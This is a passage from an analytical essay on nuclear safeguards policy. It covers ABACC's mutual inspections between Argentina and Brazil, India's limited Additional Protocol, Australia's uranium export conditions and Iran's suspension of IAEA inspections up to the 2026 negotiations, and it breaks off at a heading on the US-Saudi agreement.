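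Sources disagree about how dangerous the original rivalry was. The IAEA reports that its director general, Rafael Grossi, said at ABACC's 30th anniversary in 2021 that ABACC had helped end a potentially disastrous nuclear arms race. The Carnegie Endowment argues that competition between Argentina and Brazil never became an arms race, noting that they had no major war or deep ideological conflict. Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, was speaking at a celebration. The dates support Carnegie's view, because the two governments had been issuing joint declarations for six years before they founded ABACC. ABACC probably did more to preserve an existing friendship than to prevent an arms race.

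### How an inspection works

ABACC is a small organisation based in Rio de Janeiro. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a governing commission with two members from each country and a secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians, plus 11 support staff. The two countries swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year. The inspectors have jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions. At the end of 2024 it had 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors available, and it had used just over half of them that year.

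Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. At a Brazilian fuel factory, for example, the operator records every batch of uranium that arrives, leaves or changes form. ABACC collects the accounts and passes the changes on to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of each month. From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory, and Argentine inspectors verify it, usually alongside IAEA inspectors. They check the books, the uranium, the seals and the camera footage. If the amount of uranium does not match the figure in the books, the difference goes into the accounts as "material unaccounted for". Small differences are normal in a plant that handles powder or gas, but a large one needs an explanation.

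ABACC and the IAEA carry out short-notice random inspections at conversion and fuel plants, and 17 of ABACC's inspections in 2024 were unannounced. Inspectors also check that plants still match the designs the government has declared, since an extra pipe or door could be used to remove material.

| ABACC's work in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 | 75 |
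| Enrichment facilities among them | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Unannounced inspections among them | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Visits to check designs | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

Brazil has half as many facilities as Argentina but took up more than twice as many inspector-days. Much of that time went to the Angra 2 power station, where inspectors had to be present almost continuously between April and September while the station moved spent fuel into dry storage. Totals were similar the following year, with ABACC reporting 119 inspections at 75 facilities in 2025 and 98 available inspectors.

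The inspection effort is modest for two countries with eight power reactors between them, including two under construction. The 543 inspector-days in 2024 equal about a year's work for two or three people, although the figure excludes the IAEA's own inspectors, the secretariat and sample analysis. Such a system needs little labour because it concentrates on a known list of places.

Felipe Solá, then Argentina's foreign minister, said in 2021 that the material under ABACC's control corresponded to about 4,000 nuclear weapons. He was presumably counting the IAEA's "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. The total by that measure had reached 4,780 in 2025. The comparison sounds too alarming because most of this material is natural or low-enriched uranium, or plutonium contained in spent fuel, which a government would have to enrich or reprocess before it could make a weapon.

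ABACC argues, plausibly, that inspectors from the nuclear industry do the work better. An engineer who runs a fuel plant in Córdoba knows which parts of a fuel plant in Resende are likely to be hard to inspect. But the two industries share an interest in light inspections, and an Argentine engineer who expects Brazilian inspectors next month has some reason to be lenient. The negotiators of the Quadripartite Agreement seem to have anticipated this, since the IAEA must consider how far a plant's operators are independent of ABACC's safeguards when it decides how often to inspect the plant.

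### What the IAEA does alongside ABACC

Under Article 2 of the Quadripartite Agreement, the IAEA verifies ABACC's findings, and its checks must include "independent measurements and observations" (full text in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991). The IAEA must also take account of how well the common system works and avoid unnecessary duplication. In practice, both agencies send inspectors, share equipment and draw separate conclusions.

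The two countries had 80 surveillance cameras at the end of 2024, 47 of them owned by ABACC. ABACC and the IAEA use the same software to audit accounts. ABACC has also developed a way to sample uranium hexafluoride in enrichment plants by absorbing the gas in alumina pellets, so inspectors carry away a solid instead of a corrosive gas. Inspectors first used the method in a routine inspection in 2024, and IAEA staff were discussing whether to approve it for the agency's use.

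All four parties meet each year in a Liaison Committee to discuss problems. ENULA's *La ARN coordinó la 23 Reunión del Comité de Enlace* (2025) reports that they met in Buenos Aires in October 2025. The next meeting took place in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026. None of this suggests that the system is in trouble, and few of the IAEA's partners share so much of its routine work. The nearest equivalent is the EU's Euratom, and Jonas and colleagues compare ABACC to it.

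### A line-by-line comparison with the protocol

The useful comparison is between what the IAEA may do in Brazil and Argentina today and what it could do there under an Additional Protocol. ABACC and the protocol cannot be compared directly, because ABACC is an institution and the protocol is a set of legal rights.

| Matter | Under the Quadripartite Agreement | With an Additional Protocol as well |
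|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nuclear material and the design of the facilities that hold it | Also fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, centrifuge manufacturing, every building on a nuclear site, and equipment exports |
| Places without nuclear material | No routine access | Any building on a declared nuclear site at short notice; other declared places to resolve a question |
| Undeclared locations | Only through a special inspection, to which the state and ABACC must agree | Any place the IAEA names, to resolve a question, though the state may offer other means |
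| Environmental sampling | At places that inspectors may already visit | Also at places with no declared nuclear material, and over wide areas |
| The IAEA's annual conclusion | Declared material stayed in peaceful use | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, if the evaluation is satisfactory |

The difference in declarations matters most. Without an Additional Protocol, Brazil does not have to report how many centrifuges the navy's factory at Aramar produces, so inspectors cannot tell whether some have gone to a plant they do not know about.

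Routine inspections cover only agreed strategic points, as under any comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA normally gives a week's notice, or 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent.

Special inspections are slightly harder to arrange in Argentina and Brazil than elsewhere, because the IAEA needs both the state's and ABACC's agreement to visit additional places. Half of ABACC's commission is Brazilian and half is Argentine, so a Brazilian government that wanted to resist an inspection would have some support there. The IAEA's Board can still demand action in an urgent case, and the IAEA might value ABACC's support if the two countries disagreed with each other.

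ABACC and the Additional Protocol overlap in their use of environmental sampling. ABACC took 56 environmental samples in 2024 and had laboratories check them for uranium particles. Such particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its operator declared, which is the main worry at an enrichment plant that inspectors already visit. The protocol goes further by letting the IAEA take samples where nobody has declared any uranium, such as at a warehouse or a military workshop.

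Mutual inspection would do little to expose the hidden centrifuge workshop in an industrial suburb, the example used earlier to explain the protocol. If the workshop were in Brazil, the Argentine inspectors would visit Resende and Aramar and find the accounts in order. They might hear gossip, because people in a small industry know who has been buying unusual steel or hiring specialists, and an Argentine engineer is probably more likely to pick this up than an official from Vienna. But the special reports that ABACC must make to the IAEA concern possible losses of declared material and unexpected changes to the barriers around it, so ABACC would not have to report a rumour about a workshop.

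ABACC found no evidence in 2024 that either country had broken the bilateral agreement, which forbids nuclear explosives, but it based this finding on visits to declared facilities. Jonas and colleagues reported in 2012 that the IAEA concluded only that declared material in Brazil and Argentina had remained in peaceful activities. Neither country has brought an Additional Protocol into force since then, so the IAEA still lacks the basis for the broader conclusion that all their nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities.

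### The dispute over equivalence

Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave its reading of the suppliers' 2011 decision the same day, announcing that the group had recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as "an alternative criterion" to the Additional Protocol. Four days later, ABACC used the same phrase in the headline *Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) recognizes the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative criterion* (2011).

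This is accurate about who may buy, because the guidelines let a country qualify in either way. But the ministry left out the words "pending this". It also promised too much when it said that countries meeting the new standards would have "unimpeded access" to the technology, because suppliers kept the right to refuse.

A Brazilian defence document in the Cyber Policy Portal database goes much further, stating that the suppliers acknowledged that the Quadripartite Agreement gives, "in political terms", guarantees equivalent to those of the protocol. The 2011 text does not support this claim about assurance, because the negotiators had dropped the draft's phrase about "the same objective". The qualification "in political terms" may be meant to address this problem, but it is hard to see what a political guarantee against undeclared centrifuges would consist of.

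Goldschmidt objected to that phrase because, without a protocol, the IAEA cannot conclude that Brazil's or Argentina's declarations are complete, whatever ABACC does. He also cited a 2009 resolution in which the UN Security Council called on all states to adopt a protocol and described it, together with a comprehensive agreement, as an essential element of the safeguards system.

This argument is correct, and it was a good reason to delete the phrase about "the same objective". But it does not prove that the suppliers were wrong to let the two countries qualify. A group of exporters may accept a lower level of assurance from certain buyers, as long as it admits that the level is lower.

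That is roughly how Jonas and colleagues defend the decision. They say the group accepted that mutual inspections add something to ordinary IAEA safeguards, but never treated them as equivalent to a protocol. They also report that neither government presented the Quadripartite Agreement as a replacement for the protocol. Both argued instead that it should be enough to satisfy other countries. The Brazilian defence document shows that at least some officials were less careful about this distinction.

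Their defence makes most sense for a plant that a foreign supplier builds. The IAEA would know where the plant was, and two teams of inspectors would watch it, one of them from a neighbouring country with its own reasons to care. It would be difficult to secretly produce weapons-grade uranium there. The greater danger is that the buyer learns how the plant works and builds a copy somewhere else. ABACC would do little to detect the copy, so the suppliers have to rely on their other rule, on withholding the know-how.

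Jonas and colleagues give two further reasons for the suppliers' confidence. Both countries already had enrichment and reprocessing technology, and nobody had raised any problems in the history of the agreement. The first reason is sound, because refusing the two countries would have prevented little, but it has nothing to do with ABACC's quality. The second is too generous. The record is good, since no evidence of diversion emerged, but it includes at least one serious problem, the 2004 dispute over the panels at Resende, which concerned access under this agreement.

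So Brazil is right that suppliers can sell it enrichment equipment under the guidelines if the other criteria are met. But its critics are right about verification, because a supplier cannot point to an IAEA finding that Brazil has no undeclared nuclear material. The supplier may still think the risk is low. The Carnegie Endowment considers that South American countries have almost no reason to seek nuclear weapons, and few specialists would disagree. But this is a judgement about Brazil's intentions, and inspections are partly meant to make other countries rely less on such judgements.

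The case for adding a protocol has probably strengthened over time. Grossi argued in 2021 that both nuclear programmes had grown a good deal since 1991 and that verification should grow with them. He called for a stronger ABACC and said that protocols would be a step in this direction. His request is tactful because he presents the protocol as an addition to a successful agency and does not ask Brazil to admit that its earlier position was mistaken.

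### Argentina's position

Argentina has refused the protocol for as long as Brazil has, but less vocally. In a University of Brasília thesis on the two countries' nuclear diplomacy between 1995 and 2008, Costa finds that their aims diverged after 2000. Brazil pursued technological autonomy and international status, while Argentina wanted better access to foreign markets, but both rejected the protocol.

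Argentina exports research reactors, and some buyers and partners might prefer a supplier with an Additional Protocol, so it would seem easier to persuade Argentina to adopt one. The present government has made exports even more important. Nuclear Engineering International's *Argentina balances nuclear priorities* describes policy guidelines for 2026 that rank four goals, with high-value exports at the top, and the higher goal takes priority in any conflict. Caldero (2026), in *Argentina Takes Its Nuclear Export Plan to Vienna*, reports that the government presented its export strategy at the IAEA's General Conference on 14 September.

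President Javier Milei has also moved Argentina closer to the United States, the protocol's most persistent advocate. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia-Argentina nuclear cooperation grinds to halt as Milei pivots to US*, Argentina has joined FIRST, an American programme that helps countries prepare for small reactors, and signed a $1.2 billion contract with an American company, Meitner Energy, to build one. Plans for a Russian power plant have not progressed.

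None of this appears to have changed Argentina's position on the protocol. Argentina still has no protocol in force, and there is no public sign that Milei's government has decided to sign one. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor still lists the protocol among the steps Argentina should take. Argentine officials speak warmly of the existing system. ENULA reported that in 2025 the country's nuclear regulator marked the 31st anniversary of the Quadripartite Agreement by calling the arrangement unique in the world.

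The most likely explanation is that refusing has done Argentina very little harm, since neither its cooperation agreement with the United States nor the suppliers' 2011 rule requires it to have a protocol. If foreign customers began to turn Argentina down for lack of a protocol, it would have reason to sign, given its own ranking of goals. That does not seem to have happened, and the new American contract suggests that business is, if anything, getting easier.

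Signing would also cause trouble with Brazil. An Argentine protocol would supplement the Quadripartite Agreement, to which Brazil and ABACC are also parties, so Argentina could hardly prepare one without consulting them. Brazil would then be the only one of the two countries without a protocol. It could still point to the Quadripartite Agreement, which would remain in force, but it would find it harder to argue that mutual inspections are enough if its partner had decided otherwise. Argentina would need a fairly large reward to do this to its most important neighbour.

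For the same reason, Argentina is a more promising place for outsiders to start than Brazil. It has no nuclear submarine programme comparable to Brazil's, and it gives more weight to exports. Goldschmidt backed a Chilean diplomat's idea that Latin American states that already had a protocol should invite those without one to discuss its benefits. In 2011 he listed 14 that had one, including Chile, Uruguay and Paraguay, which all border Argentina. Their advice might be more welcome than Washington's, because none of them has nuclear weapons or much nuclear technology to sell.

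### Whether other regions could copy the model

ABACC regularly attracts interest from abroad. In September 2026, one of its officers told a UN meeting in New York on a possible Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction how Argentina and Brazil had built confidence in each other (ABACC 2026). CEBRI's *Brazil Argentina critical minerals cooperation* also treats the agency as a precedent for joint work on mining.

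Most pairs of countries with nuclear programmes could easily copy the organisation, with its secretariat of 12 and its list of engineers willing to travel. The political conditions would be harder to reproduce. Argentina and Brazil had programmes of similar size and comparable secrets, so each had as much to reveal as the other. They had not fought a major war in living memory, and their presidents had already begun to meet regularly. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts them with India and Pakistan, whose hostility drives a real arms race. Two governments in that position would probably see mutual inspections as an opportunity for spying.

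The Middle East lacks most of these conditions. An exchange of inspectors would require much more of Israel, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, than of its neighbours. Several countries in the region also have too few nuclear engineers to supply dozens of part-time inspectors.

A new agency would also achieve less than ABACC did. In 1991 the arrangement brought two countries with enrichment technology under full IAEA safeguards for the first time. Nearly all states now have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so two states that began inspecting each other would mostly repeat the IAEA's checks on declared material. This could still be worthwhile for neighbours who distrust each other or the IAEA. It would help find a hidden plant only if the new inspectors could visit undeclared sites and ask about factories and research, and governments willing to allow that could adopt the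 protocol instead.

Suppliers would also have reason to be stricter with imitators. Two states that set up a joint agency mainly to avoid the protocol would lack ABACC's long record, and their motive would be fairly obvious. The ABACC model is more likely to spread as an addition to the protocol than as a substitute for it. Europe already combines the two, with Euratom's inspectors working alongside the IAEA's in countries where the protocol is in force.

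## India and Iran: the protocol as one term of a larger bargain

Brazil refused the Additional Protocol outright. India and Iran each accepted one as part of a much larger bargain. India negotiated a protocol that left out most of the standard provisions. Iran applied the full text twice and stopped both times when relations with the other side broke down.

### The 2008 exemption for India

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its 1974 test came too late for it to join as a nuclear-weapon state, and it was unwilling to give up its weapons to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The suppliers' 1992 rule requiring comprehensive safeguards therefore shut it out of nearly all nuclear trade, and by the mid-2000s its power reactors were running short of uranium.

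In July 2005 President Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a way around the rule. India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, accept IAEA safeguards on the civil ones, sign an Additional Protocol covering them and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The United States would change its own law and persuade the other suppliers to change theirs. Bush wanted India as a partner in Asia, partly to balance China, and reactor companies in several countries hoped for orders.

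In 2006 Congress passed the legislation needed for American nuclear trade with India. According to Crail's *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol*, the law required India to make "substantial progress toward concluding" a protocol before that trade could begin, so India did not need to have one in force or even signed. That year India also agreed to put 14 of its power reactors under safeguards and keep eight outside them.

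The IAEA Board approved India's new safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. The draft, which Rediff published, is an "umbrella" agreement under which a facility comes under safeguards once India notifies the agency of it. A comprehensive agreement, by contrast, does not let the government choose what it covers.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 members, exempted India from the 1992 condition on 6 September 2008. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, among the members that wanted stricter terms, gave way after heavy American lobbying and an Indian statement reaffirming its moratorium on nuclear tests. The group noted India's commitment to sign a protocol but granted the exemption before the text was settled. Crail reports that India wrote to the IAEA the same month, listing the measures in the model protocol it was willing to accept and asking the agency to draft a protocol on that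 basis.

### What India's protocol leaves out

The Board approved India's protocol in March 2009. India accepted only one of the model protocol's many reporting duties, the one on nuclear-related exports. According to Crail, India does not have to report on subjects such as fuel-cycle research, uranium mining and nuclear-related imports. The protocol also omits complementary access, so inspectors gain no new places to visit and no new right to take environmental samples. Under another clause, the protocol will "not hinder or otherwise interfere" with any activity outside the scope of India's safeguards agreement.

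The IAEA could accept this because the Board had required the full model text only for protocols to comprehensive agreements, and India has no such agreement. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states had also negotiated their own versions, which "differ widely from each other" in what they require, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014). Two of the five states report on their nuclear trade and joint fuel-cycle work with states that have no nuclear weapons, according to The Hans India's *Of IAEA, additional protocol and nuclear weapons states* (2014). Even these two states' narrow protocols cover imports and cooperation as well as exports.

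The American protocol shows that India could have accepted much more without exposing its weapons programme. It includes most of the model's provisions but lets the United States exclude inspectors from activities with "direct national security significance". A similar Indian protocol would have let inspectors look around a civil research centre while India kept them away from its weapons laboratories. The American exclusion is broad, and the United States decides when to use it. But it has to invoke the exclusion for a particular place, which gives the agency some information. The agency learns nothing this way from India, because India's protocol doesn't let it request such access.

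### Was the condition met?

India formally met the American condition. The legislation required India to make progress towards a protocol consistent with IAEA "principles, practices, and policies", but did not list the provisions the protocol had to contain. The IAEA Board approved India's text. American negotiators could therefore report that India was delivering an Additional Protocol, although the text had little in common with the one the United States was urging Brazil to accept.

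The best defence of the weak text is that the model protocol was designed mainly to find hidden nuclear work in states that have promised to have none. India has made no such promise and openly has a weapons programme outside safeguards. Searching the whole country would have been rather pointless, because an undeclared centrifuge plant there would not have been a violation.

This defence explains why India's protocol gives no access to unknown locations, but not its other omissions. The main risk in India is that equipment, material or knowledge bought for the civil programme will help the military one. India left out declarations of imports, which would have helped the IAEA to follow foreign equipment after it arrived. It also left out access to every building on a safeguarded site, which would have helped the IAEA to check that nobody was doing unreported work next door to an inspected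 reactor. The export reporting that remains is mostly useful for checking other countries' declarations.

So the protocol condition ended up requiring little of India, and the inspections India did accept came from other parts of the deal. Safeguards on 14 reactors are a real gain for the IAEA, but critics pointed out that imported fuel for those reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. Whether the whole deal was worthwhile depends on how one weighs that drawback against closer relations with India and more nuclear power, and the protocol adds very little to either side.

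India got these terms because the United States wanted the agreement for reasons that had nothing to do with inspection. Insisting on the model text might have ended the deal. Singh's government nearly fell in July 2008, when its left-wing allies withdrew their support over the deal and forced a confidence vote. American officials who had spent three years on the agreement were unlikely to abandon it over how much India had to declare. This is a general weakness of conditions on supply, because a seller that badly wants a deal can keep the condition but let the buyer negotiate its contents, which is less embarrassing than dropping it.

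The order of events also weakened the suppliers' position. They granted the exemption in 2008, but India did not bring its protocol into force until July 2014. *India's Additional Protocol comes into force* (World Nuclear News, 2014) says the process stalled in the last years of Singh's government and resumed under Narendra Modi, who took office in May 2014. Indian officials quoted in *India more open to n-inspections* (India Environment Portal) tied the decision to nuclear imports and expected Japan, France and the United States to respond with more trade. The prospect of further benefits therefore seems to have had some influence on India even after it had secured the exemption, but it only led India to ratify a text that was already weak.

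When India handed over its ratification, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said the step contributed to the agency's efforts to get more states to adopt protocols, according to the IAEA. The agency counts India's protocol among those in force, so the total slightly overstates how far the model protocol has spread.

### Australia's uranium

Australia has the world's largest known uranium resources, so its terms of sale matter. In May 2005 its foreign minister, Alexander Downer, announced that it would sell uranium to states without nuclear weapons only if they had an Additional Protocol. The condition applied even to uranium for ordinary reactor fuel. Goldschmidt later urged other suppliers to adopt this kind of national policy. At the time, Australia also refused to sell uranium to any country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

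India was the first test of the second rule. In 2007, John Howard's government in Australia decided to sell uranium to India. Kevin Rudd's government reversed that decision, but in December 2011 the governing Labor Party voted to allow sales. Tony Abbott and Modi signed an agreement in New Delhi on 5 September 2014, about six weeks after India's protocol took effect.

Australia could therefore say that its new customer had a protocol in force. But India fits awkwardly into the 2005 policy. It is not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition, and every other buyer outside that category had to accept the full model. Yet India has nuclear weapons, so one could argue that a condition for states without them did not apply. Australia in effect treated India as a third kind of customer, with a narrower protocol than most recognised nuclear-weapon states have and without the treaty obligations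 that the other two kinds accept.

John Carlson, the former head of Australia's safeguards office, argued that the agreement itself fell short of Australia's usual terms, especially on tracking Australian uranium after delivery. In September 2015 a parliamentary committee recommended that sales wait until India had met several further conditions, including fully separating its civil and military facilities. The government did not accept the delay, and the agreement entered into force that November.

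The 2005 policy has had some value. Australia has kept the requirement for states without nuclear weapons, and most potential customers have met it. The Indian case suggests that a national condition works well with buyers who would have accepted the protocol anyway, and less well with a large market that several other suppliers are already competing for. By 2014 India could buy uranium from Kazakhstan, Russia and Canada, so an Australian refusal would have harmed Australian mines more than Indian reactors.

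### Iran's first protocol, 2003 to 2006

Iran belongs to the treaty and has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so its protocol had to include everything in the model text. Iran first accepted the protocol while under suspicion over its nuclear program. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years.

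In October 2003 the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany travelled to Tehran, where Iran agreed to sign the Additional Protocol, follow it before ratification and suspend enrichment. In return, the Europeans said Iran could expect easier access to modern technology once their concerns were resolved. Iran signed that December, and inspectors began making short-notice visits as if the protocol were in force.

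Iran's parliament never ratified the protocol. In November 2005, with the talks failing, it passed a bill requiring the government to stop applying the protocol if the IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council. On 4 February 2006 the IAEA Board voted to report Iran, and within days Iran ended its voluntary application. The Board had meant to increase the pressure on Iran, but it lost the protocol inspections it needed to judge whether the pressure was working.

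It is hard to blame the Board for this, because Iran had resumed work on enrichment and inspections would have had little force if the Board had promised never to report violations. But the episode shows how easily Iran could leave. It had accepted the protocol's duties without legally committing to them, so it could say it was only withdrawing a courtesy when it stopped cooperating.

### The 2015 deal and the halt of February 2021

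The second attempt was part of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear deal that Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted much closer monitoring and limits on its enrichment, and the other parties lifted sanctions. From 16 January 2016 Iran applied the protocol provisionally, which the model text allows a state to do before ratification.

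The deal postponed both sides' permanent commitments. Iran's government was to seek ratification of the protocol by October 2023, eight years after the deal was adopted. At the same time, the US administration was to ask Congress to end the sanctions that had until then only been suspended. This was a sensible way to build trust between governments that had very little, but it also meant that for eight years either side could take back what it had given without changing a treaty or a statute.

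President Trump did so on 8 May 2018, when he announced that the United States would leave the deal and bring back sanctions. Iran let inspections continue, but after a year it began to exceed the limits on its nuclear work, enriching uranium above the agreed 3.67 per cent from July 2019. In January 2020 it declared itself free of all operational restrictions but said it would cooperate with the IAEA "as in the past".

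Iran therefore kept applying the protocol for almost three years after the American withdrawal. It may have done so to keep European support, or to show that it was not making a bomb. It also made sense to keep the inspections as its last bargaining chip, because the other parties would miss them more than any single limit on enrichment.

Iran's parliament used the protocol as leverage in December 2020, shortly after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and before Joe Biden took office. It passed a law ordering the government to stop inspections beyond the basic safeguards agreement. According to the Arms Control Association, the law was meant to make the United States waive sanctions faster. Iran's envoy to the IAEA said that Iran would resume all its voluntary measures if the sanctions were "effectively lifted", according to the Crisis Group.

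The IAEA's own documents clearly show that Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021, though some accounts say 2023. The agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) quotes a letter in which Iran announced that it would stop applying the protocol and other measures on that day. Later agency reports also date the damage to its monitoring from then. The confusion may come from the October 2023 deadline for ratification, or from Iran's decision in September 2023 to bar several experienced inspectors.

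The news agency Tasnim's *IAEA Notified of Iran’s Decision on Additional Protocol* reports that the envoy also defended the halt on legal grounds, claiming that it conformed to paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal. In paragraph 26, Iran had stated that it would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 sets out how a party may respond to a serious breach by another. Britain, France and Germany rejected Iran's reading and accused it of breaking the deal. Their objection was weak on the protocol, because the deal recorded in advance that Iran's cooperation depended on sanctions relief.

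Iran's letter listed eight "voluntary transparency measures", and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that one of them, the modified Code 3.1, was not voluntary. This rule obliges a state to give the agency design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. It belongs to Iran's basic safeguards arrangements, and Grossi wrote that Iran could not suspend it on its own. He warned that losing the protocol would do serious harm, but the report does not record him calling the halt illegal. Iran would have found it much harder to present the halt as lawful if it had ratified the protocol.

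### What inspectors lost

Until February 2021 Iran was inspected more closely than almost any other country. Inspectors could enter the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow daily on request, and they continuously monitored the centrifuges in storage. This was fairly cheap. The IAEA put the cost of the protocol and the deal's other monitoring at €9.2 million a year, including €3 million for the protocol.

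| What Iran stopped | What the IAEA lost |
|---|---|
| The Additional Protocol | Wider declarations, and short-notice visits to places without declared nuclear material |
| Modified Code 3.1 | Early warning of new nuclear facilities |
| Modern technology and long-term presence | Instruments that measured enrichment continuously, electronic seals, and long stays for inspectors |
| Transparency on uranium concentrate | The ability to follow uranium from the ore plants onwards |
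| Transparency on enrichment | Daily access to Natanz and Fordow |
| Transparency on centrifuge parts | A running count of the rotor tubes and other parts Iran made |
| The deal's own access rules | A timetable of about 24 days for settling disputes over suspicious sites |

The protocol accounted for only part of this loss, because the 2015 deal went further than the protocol. The model protocol requires a state to declare its centrifuge workshops, for example, but the deal also put cameras in them.

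To soften the break, Grossi and Iranian officials agreed on 21 February that some monitoring would continue for up to three months, with Iran keeping the recordings. According to Iran Watch's *Envoy Highlights Three-Month Moratorium to Stop Voluntary Acceptance of IAEA Additional Protocol*, Iran's envoy said that the agency would receive the recordings if sanctions were fully removed and that Iran would otherwise delete them. This was an unusually direct offer to exchange information for benefits. It gave the United States a deadline, since a gap in the record might be impossible to fill later.

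The parties extended the arrangement by a month, and it lapsed on 24 June 2021 without an agreement on sanctions. By September the IAEA had reported that its work was "seriously undermined", according to an AFP story in Jordan News. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment installed for the deal. The agency later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, meaning it could no longer connect its earlier counts with what existed by then.

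IAEA staff continued ordinary inspections at Natanz and Fordow and measured the uranium there, which is how the world knew that Iran had begun enriching to 60 per cent in 2021 and how much it had accumulated. But the inspectors could not tell how many centrifuges Iran had built or whether it had installed some of them elsewhere, and this was the gap most useful to a government that wanted a hidden plant.

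The agency could also no longer use the protocol, its best means of investigating old suspicions. The protocol had worked as intended in 2019 and 2020, when samples taken under it revealed traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. According to the Crisis Group, Grossi later told the Board that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the findings at three of these places and had not said where the material or contaminated equipment was now.

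### Inspection in the 2026 talks

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the resulting loss of access is much worse than the one in 2021. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, so the IAEA cannot verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month.

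Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan also illustrates the trouble with early warning. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

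The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out its nuclear terms:

- Iran reaffirmed that it would never acquire nuclear weapons.
- The two sides would settle what happens to the enriched uranium, at a minimum by down-blending it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Down-blending means mixing it with less enriched uranium until it is no longer close to weapons grade.
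- The United States committed itself to ending all sanctions on Iran.
- Negotiators would settle enrichment and other nuclear questions in a final agreement within 60 days, unless both sides extended the deadline.

The memorandum gave the IAEA a specific task and left the wider inspection system for later. A return to the Additional Protocol would presumably be part of the final agreement. The sanctions relief was also provisional at first. American officials who read the draft to journalists said it would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Both governments were offering concessions they could withdraw, as they had in 2015.

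They disagreed about inspections within a week. On 23 June an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman said that inspectors were not scheduled to examine the bombed sites. Grossi replied the next day that the memorandum provided for IAEA supervision "in all letters" and that "to do that, we will have to inspect" (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*). Iran maintained that visits would come only after a final deal.

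Grossi's reading of the text was more convincing, since nobody can supervise the dilution of uranium without seeing it. But the text as reported set no date for the first visit. Iran had reason to delay, because the location and condition of the uranium were among the few things it still had to bargain with. The Americans had reason to want the inspection first, because without it they could not judge what the deal would give them.

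The 60 days ran out in August without a final deal, amid reports of an extension (The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires*). By October the IAEA had reported Iran to the Security Council (the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The same step had ended Iran's first application of the protocol in 2006, but this time Iran was no longer applying it.

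In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not even discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect its confidential data, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The worry is understandable, because a list of surviving centrifuges and their locations would help an air force choose targets, and Iran was bombed twice in nine months.

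This does not entitle Iran to refuse all inspection. It owes most of the visits it is blocking under its comprehensive safeguards agreement, which does not depend on sanctions relief, and it says it is committed to resuming them when conditions allow. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA Board on 19 November that no technical reason prevented the visits and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim (Press TV (2026), in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

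Any new agreement will have to start with these basic inspections. A restored protocol would then help the agency look for centrifuges made since 2021, but inspectors would have to reconstruct more than five years of production from Iran's records and any other evidence they could find. Iran would also have little reason to ratify the protocol before Congress had made the sanctions relief permanent, since the United States withdrew from the previous nuclear deal in 2018. The Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026) identifies a further obstacle. Iran can now ask why it should accept a protocol that Washington does not require of Saudi Arabia.

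## The United States and Saudi Arabia: a legal condition waived

In December 2019 the US Congress passed a law that normally requires new nuclear partners to have an Additional Protocol. Six years later President Trump used an exception in that law for Saudi Arabia, and his administration negotiated a substitute that covers only the places where the two countries work together. The resulting agreement was before Congress in early December 2026 and will probably take effect.

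### The 2020 condition and its exception

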